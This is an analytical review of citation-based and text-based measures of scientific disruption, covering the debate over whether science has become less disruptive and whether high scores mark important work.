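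The next step adapts a technique from language research, which gives each word a vector (a list of numbers) and adjusts it until it helps to predict the neighbouring words. Kim and colleagues give every paper two vectors, a past vector and a future vector. Training adjusts the future vector to predict the past vectors of the paper's descendants, and the past vector to predict the future vectors of the paper's antecedents. The future vector ends up pointing in roughly the average direction of the descendants' past vectors, so it summarises what the descendants draw on.

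The score is the cosine distance between the two vectors:

EDM = 1 - cos(future vector, past vector)

The EDM is 0 if P's past and future vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions. If astronomers who use P still draw on the older sorting methods, their papers' past vectors resemble P's past vector. P's future vector then resembles it too, so the EDM is low. If they draw on something else, P's two vectors diverge and the EDM rises. A co-discoverer's paper affects the EDM far less than the CD index, because one citation link is only a small part of the network around a paper.

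Kim and colleagues computed EDM for 54.9 million papers in the Web of Science, 644,000 from the American Physical Society (APS) and 7.4 million patents. Papers with higher EDM scores had higher odds of being an APS milestone paper (an odds ratio of 1.23, where 1 means no association) or a Nobel Prize-winning paper (1.34). The disruption index had no statistically significant association with either. Kim and colleagues also examined the 57 milestone papers in the bottom tenth of the disruption index and attributed 25 of the low scores to citation habits, either because co-discoverers cited each other or because one team had published its work in several parts. Some of the other 32 may simply have been important papers that consolidated existing work.

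The two measures disagree most on eleven papers, all of which Kim and colleagues describe as simultaneous discoveries by independent teams. This description is convincing for Higgs's paper, which EDM puts at about the 96th percentile, but less convincing for others. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper is near the very bottom on the disruption index and also at about the 96th percentile on EDM, but Kim and colleagues pair it with a 1964 paper by Hohenberg and Kohn. The 1965 paper shares an author with the 1964 paper and builds on its theorems, so the low disruption score seems reasonable. They also pair a 1967 paper by Weinberg with one that Glashow published six years earlier.

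The vectors can also help find simultaneous discoveries that nobody has listed. Two papers that redirect a field in the same way should have similar future vectors, so Kim and colleagues searched for papers whose future vectors are nearest neighbours and found 18,417 candidate pairs. They checked 80 highly cited pairs by hand and confirmed 64. This is a good success rate, but they didn't test the search on obscure papers or measure how many discoveries it misses.

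An EDM score is based on the angle between two lists of numbers, so readers can't check it by opening some reference lists, as they can with a CD score. The scale also depends on the training settings, so Kim and colleagues advise comparing ranks rather than raw scores. Rock-Torcivia notes that the method excludes papers with very few citations and that tracking changes over time would require compute-intensive retraining. Huang has since tried EDM on ICLR papers, where it identified highly cited work better than the CD index did.

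### Comparing what the papers are about

Every measure discussed so far treats a missing citation as a missing connection. The Entity-based Disruption Index, which S. Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead measures whether a paper's subject matter carries over into later work. It uses Medical Subject Headings, terms that experts assign to biomedical papers to describe their content. Leibel and Bornmann describe the three steps of the calculation.

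First, it compares the focal paper's terms with those of its predecessors. If the paper has four terms that appear in none of them and six that it shares with them, this part of the score is (4 - 6) / (4 + 6) = -0.2.

Next, it sorts the terms in each citing paper into those that come only from the focal paper, those that come only from the predecessors, those that come from both, and those that are new. New terms and terms only from the focal paper count as disruptive, and the rest count as consolidating. A citing paper with three terms from the focal paper alone, three new ones, two from both and two from the predecessors alone scores (3 + 3 - 2 - 2) / 10 = 0.2. The index averages this score over all the citing papers.

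Finally, it combines the two parts. With equal weights and only this one citing paper, that gives 0.5 × -0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the second part more weight because it did more to identify breakthroughs. They also tried pairs of terms instead of single terms, which rewards new combinations of familiar subjects.

A text-based score can identify ideas that later work has absorbed, which a citation index may count as displaced. If the papers citing the focal paper no longer cite the predecessor that introduced a technique but still carry the technique's subject heading, the text-based score counts this as continuity. If the terms are specific enough, the score can also distinguish papers that take up the focal paper's subject from those that cite it only in passing.

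The index still depends on citations to identify the citing papers, and a new term in one of them raises the score even if the term is unrelated to the focal paper. Few fields outside biomedicine have experts who assign terms to every paper, but researchers elsewhere can use titles, abstracts or full texts. *A Semantic Geometry for Uncovering Paradigm Dynamics via Scientific Publications* (2026), for example, measures how close in meaning a paper's citing publications are to its references, with the hypothesis that disruption scores are low where the two are close.

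Relying on authors' own wording brings a further difficulty, because a new name for an old idea looks like a new idea. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues try to detect changes of method from the text of language papers before citations reflect them. They compared the papers in the change they were tracking with 1,356 others that use words such as "attention" but are not part of that change. They did not count the word "transformer" on its own as evidence, because the way they formed the two groups meant that it never appeared in the second.

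## Has science become less disruptive?

The average CD index of papers and patents, as calculated from citation databases, fell steeply between 1945 and 2010. Critics have since traced much of the fall to references missing from those databases. A smaller decline remains after the known corrections, and researchers disagree about whether it reflects a change in science or in how scientists cite.

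Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that science had become less disruptive. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, more than 300 media outlets covered the study, and it influenced US congressional hearings and White House speeches.

### The 2023 finding

Park, Leahey and Funk used CD5, the CD index with a five-year citation window, to score about 25 million Web of Science papers published between 1945 and 2010 and 3.9 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2010. They repeated the analysis on four other collections containing 20 million papers in total. Average CD5 fell in every broad field. The table gives the fields with the smallest and largest percentage falls.

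| Field | Period | Average CD5 at the start | Average CD5 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, social sciences | 1945–2010 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Papers, physical sciences | 1945–2010 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Patents, computers and communications | 1980–2010 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Patents, drugs and medical | 1980–2010 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

The averages for papers fell fastest in the early decades. After about 1980, they fell modestly in the life and physical sciences and more steeply in the social sciences and technology. The patent averages began to level off between 2000 and 2005.

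Disruption scores also fell for papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* and for Nobel Prize-winning work, so Park, Leahey and Funk doubt that a growing number of poor papers explains the decline. They link it to a narrower use of earlier knowledge. Over the period, authors cited less varied work, older work and more of their own papers, and all three habits correlated with lower scores.

Because the CD index depends on citations, they also looked at language. A field that keeps changing direction should need new words, so they divided the number of different words in titles by the total number of words. Between 1945 and 2010, this ratio fell by 76.5% (social sciences) to 88% (technology). But the ratio is only comparable between samples of similar size, because larger samples repeat more words, and the literature grew enormously over this period. The verbs in titles also changed. Early titles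 often contain verbs of making and discovery, such as "produce", "form" and "determine". By the last decade, verbs such as "improve", "use" and "associate" had almost completely replaced them. Growth in the literature explains this change less easily. It fits a shift from discovery to refinement, though fashions in writing titles may have changed too.

On Park, Leahey and Funk's figures, the number of highly disruptive works published each year barely changed, but their share of all works fell. They sorted works with positive scores into four equal bands, and the counts in the upper bands stayed nearly flat while annual output rose sharply.

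### Records without references

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a bug in the plotting software had left the highest scores off the 2023 study's histograms. The histograms omitted 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents, all with a score of exactly 1. The bug affected only the graphs, and the calculated averages included all of these papers and patents.

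A few scores of 1 can dominate an average when most scores are near zero. The papers scoring 1 are 4.3% of the 22.5 million in the reanalysis, so they add about 0.043 to the average. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) put the average score at 0.040 in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, their reply to the critics. So the other 96% of papers must average roughly zero.

If the share of papers scoring 1 falls over time, the average falls with it. Suppose a database lists no references for 30% of one year's papers, and that these papers all score 1 while the rest average 0.02. The year's average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.02 ≈ 0.31. If better record-keeping later cuts the share to 3%, the average drops to 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.02 ≈ 0.05, even though the papers with listed references still average 0.02.

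Holst and colleagues argue that this is what happened. When they removed the papers scoring 1 from the Web of Science data, the decline almost disappeared. Removing the patents scoring 1 made the decline for patents substantially smaller. Their Web of Science data did not include reference counts, so they examined 39.9 million papers from SciSciNet, a free database. Of the papers scoring 1 there, 97% had no listed references, as did 78% of the patents scoring 1. The share of records with no references fell over time for both papers and patents, and removing only those records had much the same effect as removing everything that scored 1.

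They then checked the original documents. They drew 238 papers recorded as having no references at random to find 100 whose text they could open, and 93 of those 100 contained references. So did 98 of 100 patents. The seven papers without references were four items from lists of abstracts, a conference paper, a news article in *Nature* and a technical report.

Part of the steady count of highly disruptive work may also consist of faulty records, because every zero-reference record that has been cited falls in the top band.

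*Nature* published the critique on 12 August 2026. VUB (2026), the Brussels university where most of the critics work, gives its title as *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*, which is much more cautious than the preprint's title. In the university's bolder statement, the research leader, Vincent Ginis, says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but that this does not mean science is becoming more groundbreaking.

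### The dispute over regression controls

The 2023 study tried to account for changing citation habits, in part with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how scores change from year to year among papers that are alike in other respects, such as field and number of references. Holst and colleagues object that the model is linear, meaning that each extra reference changes the predicted score by the same amount. In their SciSciNet version, each one lowers it by about 0.005. The model therefore predicts that a paper with no references will score only about 0.005 more than a paper with one, but a paper with no references actually scores 1.

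Adding a yes-or-no variable for whether a record has zero references raised the share of variation that the model explains from 15% to 95% for papers and from 10% to 52% for patents. The estimated decline in disruptiveness shrank from 0.16 to 0.04 for papers between the mid-1940s and 2011, and from 0.37 to 0.16 for patents between 1980 and 2010.

Holst and colleagues conclude that the decline in disruptiveness is largely gone for papers. Park and colleagues point out that the same table contains a statistically significant decline, which Holst and colleagues do not discuss. Both descriptions fit the numbers, because the new variable removed three quarters of the estimated decline for papers and somewhat more than half for patents.

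When Park and colleagues fit the critics' model to Web of Science data, the remaining decline for papers is larger, at 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They compare this with the gap between the average paper, at 0.040, and the average Nobel-winning paper, at 0.131. The remaining decline is still far smaller than the falls in the raw averages, which were 0.36 for the physical sciences and 0.48 for the social sciences. Statistical significance adds little, because with 22 million papers even a tiny change would be significant. It is more informative that about five eighths of the decline had happened by 1980.

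Park and colleagues also took precomputed SciSciNet scores that exclude papers with no references and converted them into percentiles. The average fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. On the same kind of scale, the share of women in research teams rose by 13.6 points and team size by 28.0. But because CD scores cluster around zero, a tiny change in score can move a paper by many percentile points. Publication year accounts for only about 1% of the variation in these percentiles.

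### The dispute over random citations

Another control in the 2023 study compared real citations with random ones. A program takes two citations, say A citing B and C citing D, and swaps them so that A cites D and C cites B. It keeps the swap only if the publication years still match. After a huge number of swaps, every paper has as many references and citations as before, but chance decides which papers they connect. Park, Leahey and Funk made ten such networks and compared each paper's real score with its ten random ones:

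z = (real score - average random score) / standard deviation of the random scores

The average z fell over time, so papers seemed to be growing less disruptive than chance would make them.

Holst and colleagues plotted the random scores and found that they decline almost exactly as the real ones do. They attribute this to the zero-reference records, which still have no references after the swaps and so still score 1. The gap between the real and random averages also narrows over the years. They argue that z falls because its denominator, the standard deviation of the random scores, shrinks in later years, so a given gap amounts to more standard deviations.

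Park and colleagues reply that the swaps preserve much more than the zero-reference records. In a large random network, a later paper hardly ever cites both the focal paper and one of its references, so type B papers almost vanish. The number of type R papers stays about the same. A paper's random score is then close to

citations / (citations + R)

which falls as R grows, whether or not the database contains zero-reference records. They are right that two matching curves cannot single out one cause. But their argument also concedes that growth in the literature lowers the average CD index even when citations are random, and that is close to the complaint Petersen and colleagues had made.

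Park and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison with the version of the index that leaves out R. The real scores decline and the random ones stay flat. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the random data contain hardly any type B papers. Without R, every cited paper in those data scores about F / F = 1, so the random line would stay flat however the share of zero-reference records changed.

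Their other check is more convincing. A regression that includes each paper's random score as well as the zero-reference variable still shows a decline of 0.044 for papers and 0.068 for patents.

### Editorials and children's books

The reply's most damaging criticism concerns SciSciNet. Papers scoring 1 make up 23.1% of the critics' SciSciNet sample, compared with 4.3% of the papers in Web of Science. Park and colleagues managed to match about half the sample, 23.6 million entries, to records in Web of Science that state the type of document. They classed 19.7% of the matched entries as something other than research:

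- 2.8 million were editorials, letters, obituaries, corrections and similar items.
- 1.5 million were books, meeting abstracts and conference proceedings.
- About 254,000 were reviews of books, films, performances and the like.

A search of titles also found 456 *For Dummies* guides, 26 Dr. Seuss books and five Captain Underpants books. Such books don't normally have references, so an empty reference list doesn't indicate a database error. Park and colleagues used another database to classify the sample and found that non-research content fell from 40% in 1945 to 8% in 2010. They argue that this decline alone could explain why zero-reference records became rarer in SciSciNet. The 19.7% figure is somewhat high because it includes proceedings papers, and computer scientists publish much of their main research at conferences.

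Park and colleagues also rechecked the critics' 100 papers. They found 48 in Web of Science, which had properly recorded the references of 45. The 2023 study had excluded the other three because they were not in English or not research articles. The 93% figure therefore applies to SciSciNet, not to the 972,161 papers from Web of Science.

Those papers are still a problem for the original result. They come from data that already excluded editorials and book reviews, and the decline almost disappears when those papers are removed too. Park and colleagues object that the critics removed too much, because some papers scoring 1 have ordinary reference lists. They also say they kept zero-reference works on purpose, because pioneering work sometimes has nothing to cite. Their examples include the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement and Dennis Gabor's invention of holography.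 These are good examples, but far too few to justify giving every cited zero-reference record the top score.

The two sides also disagree about whether the critics properly reproduced the Web of Science analysis. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Holst says his team reproduced it and that their critique holds, while Funk says they did it improperly. Outsiders can't easily check because Web of Science is not openly available.

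### Longer reference lists

Petersen and colleagues think the average score would have fallen even with perfect records because of citation inflation, which is the growth in the number of papers and in the length of their reference lists. A small calculation shows how longer lists lower the score.

Suppose 100 later papers cite a focal paper, and each has a 2% chance of also citing any given one of its references. If the focal paper has 10 references, the chance that a citing paper cites none of them is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so F = 82 and B = 18. Suppose each reference is also cited by 20 papers that do not cite the focal paper, with no overlap, so R = 200. With 40 references, the chance of citing none drops to about 45%, so F = 45, B = 55 and R = 800.

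| References in the focal paper | F | B | R | CD index | Score without R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | 18 | 200 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 45 | 55 | 800 | -0.01 | -0.10 |

Later authors are exactly as likely to cite each reference as before, yet the paper has gone from disruptive to very slightly consolidating.

The 2023 study already addressed this objection, in part by subtracting the number of references in the focal paper from R. In the example, this would reduce R from 200 to 190 and from 800 to 760. The scores would be 0.22 and -0.01, so the correction barely changes them.

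Leaving out R doesn't solve the problem either. The last column shows that a longer reference list still turns type F papers into type B. This weakens one of the reply's supporting results, that the version without R fell by 16 percentile points in Web of Science with zero-reference papers excluded.

The regressions are a better answer because they compare papers with the same number of references. But they assume that each extra reference lowers the score by the same amount. In the example, the first few extra references lower it more than later ones do, so a straight line would miss part of the effect.

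According to Wu and colleagues, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) examined 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and found a trend no larger than noise after controls. The Economist adds that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Wu and colleagues object that the study begins after the steepest part of the fall and leaves out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, which may exclude disruptive work. The objection about dates is strong because, in the Web of Science regression, only 0.018 of the 0.082 decline came between 1995 and 2010, leaving little for a study of those years to detect.

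Whether to adjust the index for longer reference lists depends on why the lists grew. If they grew only because online searching made references easier to add, the extra references are mostly noise, and the adjustment improves the measure. If each paper now depends on more earlier work, the adjustment removes some of the consolidation the index is supposed to detect. Citation counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

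### Patent citations before 1976

The patent data have a simpler fault. Park, Leahey and Funk used a database that begins in 1976 and left out citations to older patents. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, give the example of a 1980 patent that cites 13 others, all published between 1958 and 1974. It has no references in Park, Leahey and Funk's data, while a 2003 patent that cites 11 others, the oldest from 1987, keeps all 11.

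With the older citations restored, the average score in 1980 is 0.09 instead of 0.39. Both averages are 0.05 in 2010, so the fall shrinks from 0.34 to 0.04, and the missing citations account for 88% of the original decline. As a check, Macher and colleagues moved the cut-off from 1976 to 1986 and then to 1996. Each time, a similarly steep fall appeared in the years just after the new cut-off. The bias was largest in mechanical patents and smallest in information technology, where inventors cite newer work.

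The correction exposes a weakness in the zero-reference variable that both sides of the *Nature* dispute rely on. Suppose a patent from 1982 cites ten earlier patents, eight of them from before 1976. The 2023 data would list only two references, so the patent would not count as a zero-reference record even though most of its predecessors are missing. Holst and colleagues and Park and colleagues both estimate a remaining patent decline of about 0.16, which is probably too high.

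Park and colleagues defend their patent data by saying that it is standard practice to count only citations to granted US utility patents, the ordinary kind that protects inventions. They consider records of foreign patents, applications and scientific articles too patchy. Among the critics' 100 patents, they found only one missing citation that met the 2023 study's criteria. This is a fair answer about foreign patents and articles, but it does not explain why citations to older US patents should be left out, when 49 of the 100 patents have such citations and Macher and colleagues were able to include them.

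Macher and colleagues accept the index, but they extended the analysis to 2016 and added citations to patent applications, which became common after a change in US law. They found that the average has been fairly stable since 2005 and that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen, particularly since 2008. Wu and colleagues later summarized this work as showing a more modest decline that persists, whereas *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* describes it as showing an increasing rate of disruption in several patent fields.

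### The inventory of 105 studies

Park and colleagues also cite the number of other studies that have found a decline as evidence. The large majority of the 105 studies in Wu and colleagues' inventory found one. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the inventory's five authors.

The inventory draws on 1,587 works that cite at least one of four articles on disruption, two of which Funk co-wrote, and on others added by hand. It includes only those with empirical results about change over time, whatever the direction. This is a reasonable way to find studies that use the index. Many of the studies are mainly about something else, such as team size, and report the trend only in passing, which reduces the risk that journals published only the striking results. But the inventory doesn't weight the studies by quality or combine their estimates, so it can't be used to estimate how large the decline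 is.

Many of the studies also share a source of data, so the total overstates how much independent support there is. The inventory lists twenty that use Microsoft Academic Graph and seven that use SciSciNet, which derives from it. A fault in the older records could produce the same false decline in many of these studies unless the researchers filtered it out. Park and colleagues dismiss the critics' SciSciNet data as severely flawed, so they can hardly count every SciSciNet study in the inventory as independent support without checking how each one handled the same records.

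Some entries in the inventory are weak evidence of a trend. In one, on craniofacial surgery, more of the most disruptive papers came from the 1980s than from any other decade. Several others report that something associated with disruption, such as newcomers in a research team, has become less common. Wu and colleagues treat this as consistent with a decline. The inventory even includes the critique by Holst and colleagues, because the year effects in its regressions are negative.

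Evidence that doesn't use citations is more valuable here, since missing references and longer reference lists can't affect it. Wu and colleagues cite a text analysis of US patents by Bowen and colleagues, in which average disruptive potential fell to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. But another study in the inventory compared text and citation measures for patents and found that the CD index declined steadily while the text-based measure fluctuated with the economy. The inventory also includes research showing that leading firms now lose their position less often than in the late 1990s, but this doesn't show whether new papers displace old ones.

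A few fields go against the trend, including fetal surgery and, in some studies, AI. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence against a mechanical explanation, because they would expect a mechanical cause to affect every field alike. That inference is doubtful, because database coverage, reference lists and the number of papers change at different speeds in different fields.

### How much of the decline remains

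For papers, the critics' model leaves a decline of about 0.04 in SciSciNet and 0.08 in Web of Science, so the two sides disagree less about the numbers than their public statements suggest. Both declines are smaller than the one in the original averages, and most of the remaining decline came before 1980. For patents, the decline is small once the older citations are restored. None of these analyses shows a clear fall in the number of highly disruptive works, and the number of highly disruptive patents has probably grown.

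The cause of the remaining decline is still unsettled. Part of it may come from longer reference lists, and no one has measured how large that part is, so it is premature for Funk, as quoted by INSEAD, to say that the interesting question is no longer whether disruptiveness is declining but why. Some of the text-based evidence for a decline doesn't depend on the faulty records, and for that reason alone VUB goes too far in saying that there is no convincing evidence of any decline in groundbreaking research.

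Evidence about research productivity also can't settle whether science has become less disruptive. The Economist mentions a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that found technological progress in many industries was becoming more expensive every year. But costs can rise without changing the balance between disruptive and consolidating work. The citation evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that, since the 1940s, authors have become somewhat more likely to cite a paper together with the work it built on.

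## Do high scores mark important or original work?

High CD scores are not a reliable sign of important or original work. Papers that experts name as clear examples of disruption tend to score high. But prize-winning papers and other recognised breakthroughs often score no higher than ordinary papers, partly because most of them add to earlier work without replacing it.

### Originality, replacement and cumulative progress

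Someone who takes a high score as praise could have in mind originality, the replacement of earlier work, or cumulative progress. An original paper offers something new. A paper that replaces earlier work answers the same question better, so researchers stop needing the old answer. Cumulative progress describes a field more than a single paper, and it means that researchers keep what earlier work established and add to it.

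In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz reported the first planet found around a Sun-like star. Their paper scores 0.21 in the data of Lin and colleagues, which puts it in roughly the top 1%. Its most-cited reference is a 1991 survey, co-written by Mayor, of how many nearby Sun-like stars have companion stars. The discovery was certainly original and gave astronomers a new kind of object to study, but it did not make the survey's findings any less true.

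In the same year, Wolfgang Ketterle's team cooled sodium atoms into a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter that Satyendra Nath Bose and Albert Einstein had predicted in the 1920s. Ketterle won a Nobel Prize, but the paper scores -0.58, in the bottom 3%. Lin and colleagues think it scores low because the experiment confirmed a theory rather than displacing one. It also likely scores low because a team in Colorado had made a condensate from rubidium atoms a few months earlier, and later authors often cite both experiments.

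Cumulative work can score high. Suppose a meta-analysis pools the results of ten trials of a drug. Of 100 later papers, 80 cite only the meta-analysis, 10 cite it along with some of the trials, and 10 cite only trials. The meta-analysis scores (80 - 10) / 100 = 0.7, although its purpose was to preserve what the trials had found. Leibel and colleagues excluded review articles from their study for this reason, since authors often prefer not to cite both a review and its sources.

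Deng and Zeng's 2023 physics study, described in Leibel and Bornmann's review, compared 1,671 review articles with 87 papers that journal editors had selected as milestones. On the CD index, the review articles averaged the 65th percentile and the milestones the 64th. An earlier study had found that reviews score lower than the papers they cite, but it counted as reviews only articles in journals with both "annual" and "review" in their titles.

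A score also depends on how many references a paper's authors chose to include. Huang and Xie (2026) found in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the average score among 47 million papers turns negative at about 11 references. A single reference can make a large difference. One 2015 paper on "sleeping beauties" (papers that go unnoticed for years) scores -0.541 within a collection of 165 papers on the subject, but would score -0.176 without its reference to one highly cited 2004 paper.

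Later authors' citation habits also affect the score. Larrègue and Gingras point out that Karl Marx and Émile Durkheim are still among the most cited sociologists in the world. If a sociologist with a new idea cites Marx out of courtesy, every later author who cites both the new paper and Marx adds to the new paper's type B count, whether or not Marx influenced the idea. Leibel and Bornmann call such citations noise, because the index treats every citation as a sign of intellectual dependence.

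### Papers that experts nominated

The most favourable evidence comes from a 2019 survey that asked 20 scholars, in fields from mathematics to economics, to name papers in their own fields that had either broken with earlier work or extended it. They gave 190 responses. Lin and colleagues report an average score of 0.21 for the papers named as disruptive and -0.011, which is in the bottom 13%, for those named as consolidating.

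They summarise the agreement as an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.83. This means that if someone picked one disruptive and one consolidating nominee at random, the disruptive one would have the higher score about 83% of the time. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly.

An AUC of 0.83 is good, but the test was fairly easy. The scholars chose the papers themselves after seeing definitions and an example of each kind, so they probably named clear cases, and most papers are not clear cases. Because the survey compared two groups of notable papers, it supports the claim that the index can distinguish disruption from consolidation among well-known work, but it provides little evidence about whether high-scoring papers are more important.

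### Prizes, milestones and breakthroughs

Nobel-winning papers allow a more direct test of importance, but the results conflict. The table shows four comparisons from Leibel and Bornmann's review.

| Prize-winning papers | Comparison papers | Result on the CD index |
|---|---|---|
| 877, from 1902–2009 | 3.4 million from the same journals and years | Prize papers average 0.10, in the top 2% |
| 164, from 1964–2000 | 9,034 from the same journals and years | Prize papers score 0.07 higher, after controls |
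| 557, from 1900–2016 | 557 from the same journal issues | No real difference (0.236 and 0.239) |
| 268, from 1991–2014, including Lasker Award winners in medicine | Five for each, with the same year and number of authors and similar citation counts | Prize papers score slightly lower, but not significantly |

The two studies that include papers from the early 1900s are the least trustworthy, because missing references inflate the scores of many old papers. The other two still disagree, possibly because only the last study compared prize papers with others cited about as often. Prize papers collect far more citations than their neighbours, and a paper with many citations can more easily outweigh its references. The field may also matter, since Nobel-winning papers in medicine tend to be more consolidating than those in physics.

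Physics milestones do somewhat better. In one study, 39 milestones from *Physical Review Letters* scored about 0.15 higher on the CD index than papers with similar reference counts, numbers of authors and publication years. On DI5, which leaves out weakly linked type B papers, the gap was 0.24. A similar study of 21 milestones from *Physical Review E* found a gap of 0.03 on the CD index, too small to distinguish from chance, and 0.08 on DI5.

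S. Wang and colleagues, who designed the text-based index that uses medical subject headings, found that 321 articles behind the breakthroughs *Science* magazine announces each year had lower CD scores than comparable papers, though the difference was only just significant. CD scores were also lower for 2,002 papers that expert reviewers in biology and medicine had praised for new findings, technical advances and similar merits. The text-based index did pick out both groups, but because its designers ran the test, an independent repeat would be useful.

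In the newest test, Huang and Xie compared ordinary papers with six collections of celebrated work, including Nobel and Turing Award papers. They found that reference disruption, the average of a paper's scores against each of its references, separated the two groups more sharply and consistently than the CD index did. The choice of index can also reverse a finding, because average CD scores fall as team size increases, while average reference disruption scores rise.

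Plain citation counts identify milestones and Nobel-winning papers more consistently than the CD index. This is awkward for the index, which was meant to show what citation counts miss. The result may be partly circular, because experts can look up a paper's citations before deciding it was a milestone.

### Researchers' ratings of their own papers

Leibel and colleagues used a survey that asked scientists in Norway about three of their own papers, one highly cited, one moderately cited and one little cited. The scientists rated each paper's originality, importance and other qualities, and said whether they would call it groundbreaking. The final sample has 1,214 papers by 459 authors, who called 27% of the papers groundbreaking. Authors hardly ever called a paper groundbreaking if they had rated it low on either originality or importance, so their answers are a reasonable proxy for both.

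The analysis compares papers by the same author, which removes the effect of differences in how generous authors are to themselves. It also adjusts for discipline, publication year, type of contribution and number of references.

| Sample | Difference on the CD index | Difference on DI5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,214 papers | -0.0026 | 0.0016 (not significant) |
| Only papers with at least 10 citations and at least 75% of their references in the database | -0.0053 | -0.0013 (not significant) |

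A negative number means that groundbreaking papers scored lower. Even a difference of 0.0026 can move a paper well down the ranking, because half of all the papers score between -0.005 and 0. Both results were worse for the indices with better data, which suggests that missing references were not hiding a positive link.

The study is limited because authors may misjudge their own work, the survey did not define "groundbreaking", and all the authors worked in Norway. It also covers papers from 2015 to 2018 and counts their citations over only five years, which may be too short for work that is recognized slowly. Still, an index that reliably identified original and important papers should have shown at least a small positive difference.

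Disruption scores also vary with the kind of originality. Leahey, Lee and Funk found in 2023 that, among a set of very highly cited papers, new methods were associated with higher scores and new theories and results with lower ones. If this pattern holds for other papers, a field whose best-known papers introduce methods, as interpretability's often do, could score higher than one whose best-known papers report discoveries, without being more original.

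### Most breakthroughs build on what was there

These failures would be less surprising if breakthroughs seldom overturned earlier work. Wuestman, Hoekman and Frenken (2020), in *A typology of scientific breakthroughs*, classified 335 articles from *Science*'s annual breakthrough lists. They asked whether each began from a question or an object of study, whether that starting point was already known, and whether the result agreed with earlier literature. Of the articles, 77% answered a known question in a way that fitted existing theory, and only 11% challenged the literature.

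By these figures, most breakthroughs would score low even on an index that perfectly detected which papers overthrew earlier work. The failed tests are therefore strong evidence against using the CD index to find important papers, but much weaker evidence against using it to find papers that displaced others.

Newig, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences*, go further and argue that science advances mainly by accumulation. Even famous revolutions tend to keep much of the old knowledge. Newton's mechanics, for example, survives within relativity as a special case that works well at low speeds. They also cite a 2024 analysis by Krauss of 761 major breakthroughs, which found that virtually all had developed cumulatively. That result depends a good deal on the definition of "cumulative", because almost any discovery qualifies if it only has to use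 some earlier knowledge.

Consolidating scores don't show that a field is making cumulative progress. Newig and colleagues use two separate scales, one running from consolidating to disruptive and the other from cumulative to fragmented. In a fragmented field, researchers work on separate problems and don't build on one another's results. The two scales give four combinations, so a field can be both consolidating and fragmented.

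| | Cumulative | Fragmented |
|---|---|---|
| **Consolidating** | Researchers replicate, refine and pool earlier findings | Small schools refine their own ideas and ignore one another |
| **Disruptive** | A rigorous test refutes an accepted theory, and others build on the result | Attention moves to a new topic or vocabulary, and old questions stay unanswered |

The CD index can at best place a paper on a scale from consolidating to disruptive. If members of a school of thought always cite its founders, their papers will score as consolidating even if the latest ones add no knowledge to the first. In a field with good reviews and meta-analyses, authors can cite those instead of older papers, so scores may rise while knowledge steadily accumulates.

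Newig and colleagues suspect that several kinds of paper score high without disrupting anything. Some give an old idea a new name, and later authors cite only the newer paper. Some become so famous that people cite them to show they belong to a group. Others fail to cite relevant earlier work, or summarise it so well that nobody needs to cite it again. These explanations are plausible, but Newig and colleagues did not measure how such papers score. They did find more than 4,900 papers that promise a "fresh look" in the title, abstract or keywords. The social sciences account for 27% of these papers but only 8% of the database. This is evidence of a taste for novelty, but its link to disruption scores has not been tested.

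### Iraq and Nigeria in first place

Larrègue and Gingras sharply criticized the index in 2026, in response to a study in *Science* by Cui and colleagues. The study reported that scientists' work becomes less disruptive as they age, and that countries with younger researchers, such as China and India, produce more disruptive work.

Larrègue and Gingras first object that Cui and colleagues define disruption as the replacement of established ideas but measure a change in reference lists. Such a change can have many causes, and there is no accepted theory of why scientists cite what they cite. Averaging over millions of papers doesn't help if the index measures something other than the replacement of ideas. Larrègue and Gingras compare the search for better indices to improving a hygrometer, which measures humidity, in the hope of measuring temperature better.

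They then used Cui and colleagues' own data to label the countries that the published chart had left unnamed.

| Country | Share of papers with a positive score | Average career age of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 57.5% | 5.2 years |
| Nigeria | 56% | 5.5 years |
| India (26th) | 34.3% | not given |
| China (66th) | 26.9% | 5.4 years |

Researchers in Iraq, Nigeria and China have had careers of nearly the same length, so age cannot explain why the first two countries have twice China's share. Larrègue and Gingras offer three explanations. Iraqi and Nigerian scientists may be making breakthroughs at an extraordinary rate, though Larrègue and Gingras assume nobody believes this. The index may reflect citation habits unrelated to a paper's ideas. Or authors may be replacing internationally known references with national ones that suit local concerns. The ten highest-ranked countries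 average 2,608 authors each and the ten lowest average 40,348, which fits either of the last two explanations, although the link between a country's number of authors and its score is weak across all countries.

Database coverage could be another cause. If OpenAlex, the source of the data, covers local journals poorly, its records of papers from small research systems will lack many of the papers' references, which tends to raise their scores.

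Larrègue and Gingras also dispute the claim by Cui and colleagues that US scientists began citing older work because the country ended mandatory retirement in 1994. They reply that the estimated effect is only about 0.3 years and is significant in just two of the years studied. In the Web of Science, references are on average 10 years old in US papers and 9.9 years old in UK papers. France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, but none has a higher share of disruptive papers than the United States.

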